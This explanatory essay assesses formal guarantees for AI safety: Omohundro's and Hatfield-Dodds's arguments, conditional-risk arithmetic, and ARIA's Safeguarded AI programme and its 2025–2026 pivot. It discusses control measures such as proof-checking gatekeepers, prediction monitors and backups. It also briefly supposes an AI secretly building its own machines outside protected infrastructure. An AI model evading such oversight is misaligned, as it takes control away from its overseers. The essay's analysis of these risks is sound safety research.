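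Omohundro accepted that the rarity of formal methods was some evidence of serious difficulties. He expected formal methods to become more common because AI would create more dangerous adversaries and make proofs easier to produce. He reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and the Lean proofs of that year confirm their prediction. But easier proofs address only one obstacle. The Mars engineers could not have proved that the landing would succeed, even with unlimited mathematical help, because nobody could give them exact premises about the wind, the dust and every component.

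Another participant in the discussion described a difficulty that doesn't depend on physics. A programmer can prove that a program always meets its specification, whatever an attacker sends it. Proving that the program never harms anything else is much harder, because the proof would need a description of every other system the program could reach. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world.

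When participants pressed him, Omohundro described the narrower goal of protecting software, hardware and other infrastructure from attacks by AI. This goal doesn't require a theory of what every molecule does in the body, so it avoids much of Dickson's case, but it also gives up much of the 2023 claim. An AI system that built its own machines in a hidden place would be outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that hidden systems were a potentially huge problem and thought the risk would be highest before all AI systems ran on proven infrastructure.

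### Beyond current science, and uncompetitive?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, favours formal verification as one method among several. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he criticised two claims about what it could do for AI safety.

One proposal was that DNA machines should prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He thought a world model only moves the problem, because its builders still have to convince everyone that it matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't happen.

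The best answer is to prove a narrower claim. Nobody can show that a genetic sequence is harmless in every body, but proving that a machine can't make certain listed pathogens only requires comparing the letters of sequences. This approach accepts the objection to the full specification. A proof adds a lot to threat modelling if people usually list the right assumptions and then reason badly from them, but very little if they usually leave out an assumption.

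His other criticism was that verified software can't replace capable AI. He didn't expect explicitly written programs to outperform machine learning at what it does best, so developers would use learned systems anyway and have to deal with their risks. He argued that restricting AI to being a passive tool wouldn't last either, because anyone can repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and have a robot carry it out.

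A gate answers part of this, because developers can keep the learned system and the proof covers only its proposals. Dalrymple and his co-authors also expect the work to decrease over time, since developers could reuse the same specifications and verification methods for each new system, while many tests have to be repeated. But a gate refuses some harmless proposals and is useless for tasks that nobody can specify. A competitor without a gate can offer more, which was the argument against provable designs in 2013. A law requiring everyone to use gates would remove that advantage, much as aircraft makers can't gain by skipping certification, but it would have to apply wherever people build powerful AI.

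### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Suppose developers prove that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, provided that their world model is right, and suppose there is a 1% chance that it is wrong. The total risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the model is right) × 0.99 + P(disaster if the model is wrong) × 0.01.

The proof limits the first probability to 0.000001 but gives no information about the second, which could be as high as 1. The developers can therefore conclude from the proof only that the total risk is at most 0.00000099 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the figure they proved.

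| Proven limit if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Limit on the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

Making the model ten times more reliable cuts the limit to a tenth, while making the proof a thousand times stronger barely changes it. The actual risk may be far below 1%, because a system with a wrong model usually won't cause a disaster. If the developers had good evidence that such a system would cause one in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, the limit would fall to about 11 in a million. That evidence would have to come from tests, backup systems or experience.

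The risk that the model is wrong grows with time, just as small risks add up over repeated self-modifications. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the probability that the guarantee holds for n steps at no less than (1 − ε)^n. The delivery robot makes five decisions a second, or 180,000 in a ten-hour night. If ε is one in a million, the probability that the guarantee holds is at least 98.2% for an hour and 83.5% for a night, but the lower bound falls to 0.45% for thirty nights.

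Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then stopping it unless it passes verification again. They also want a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens, and a trustworthy backup that takes over when the two don't match. A self-driving car can't just switch off on a motorway, so its backup might pull the car over and stop it. These measures help if signs that the model is wrong appear before the harm occurs.

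The proof itself may also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, examines this problem, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its main case. It argues that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster as one in a billion, the figure applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or the calculation might contain a mistake. If one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw is a million times the calculated risk, so we learn little about the actual risk from the calculation.

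Careful calculations have failed because the model behind them was wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the bomb released the equivalent of 15 million tons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

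The same arithmetic applies to a safety proof with several possible faults. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, a 2% chance that the specification leaves out a serious harm, and a 0.1% chance that the proof contains an error. The chance of at least one fault is then at most about 3.1%, whether or not the faults are independent. A good proof checker can make the chance of a proof error very small, but it doesn't reduce the other two risks. For proofs about neural networks, even the risk of a proof error matters, because many verification programs still give wrong results.

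Adding a second safety argument can help more than strengthening the first. If either argument alone would be enough to rule out a disaster, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, provided that the flaws are independent. Two proofs from the same world model don't have independent flaws, because one false premise would invalidate both.

### ARIA's attempt

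The largest test of guaranteed safe AI has been Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that began in 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave Dalrymple £59 million to direct it. Nora Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally aimed to show that leading AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

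The plan had three parts. Theorists and programmers would create a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. A new non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper needs. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had received funding for these applications by April 2025.

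ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply most of what the specialised team was meant to build, and that he would probably not have selected any applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

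In 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser, as director. Her revised plan no longer counts on timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which it considers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original applications were meant to show a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. That depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which ARIA concluded events had ruled out.

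By December 2026 ARIA was still building and testing its tools and had reported no finished AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. It was funding 22 theoretical projects, which it says are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. One applied team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled those supply chains mathematically, and begun testing tools with companies. Eight new cybersecurity projects had received £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of everyday software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

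ARIA stopped before it had built a gatekeeper, so this record doesn't show that gatekeepers can't work. The record supports the worry about competition more than the worry about mathematics. AI progress made proofs easier to produce, but it also shortened the time in which governments might have agreed to require them. The programme also moved from fields with difficult world models, such as clinical trials, to software, which is much easier to describe exactly.

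### Where someone can check the assumptions

Safety proofs have their best record in software. Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA paid for formally verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that carries people. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break it. *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* (UA.News) describes a four-week project in which AI agents, with human review, proved security properties of parts of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. When the researchers gave the agents older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed and the agents identified the flaws. This is a useful check on the specification, because a specification that was too weak would have let those flaws through.

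Even here, a proof's assumptions can fail. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's software-testing company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson notes that a proof does not protect against faulty hardware or mistakes by users. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers also can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

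In these cases, unlike the harder ones, someone can test the premises before relying on them, or notice in time when one becomes false.

| Task | What the proof assumes | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep messages secret | The hardware runs the code correctly, and nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly | Test the hardware and follow attempts to solve the problems |
| Stop a robot before it hits anyone | Limits on braking distance, sensor errors and how fast people move | Measure them, and monitor them during use |
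| Refuse to make listed pathogens | The list includes the dangerous ones | Experts can review the list, but it will miss new designs |
| Make only DNA that is harmless to people | How any molecule behaves in any human body | No known method |
| Give only harmless advice | What people will do with the advice | No known method |

Engineers can sometimes specify exactly what a complicated machine must do even when they can't do the same for one of its parts. Dalrymple and his co-authors point out that nobody can write an exact definition of "pedestrian" for a car's camera system, yet engineers can state exactly that the whole car must keep a certain distance from other objects. They can prove that the car does so in listed conditions, assuming its sensor errors stay within a stated limit. Outside those conditions, a backup system that relies on fewer assumptions has to satisfy a shorter specification.

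An open-ended AI system can contain narrow parts of this kind. A chatbot that helps run a laboratory might discuss anything with the staff but order DNA only through a gate that rejects listed pathogens. The proof would cover the orders but not the conversations, in which the chatbot could still explain to someone how to alter a harmless virus by hand.
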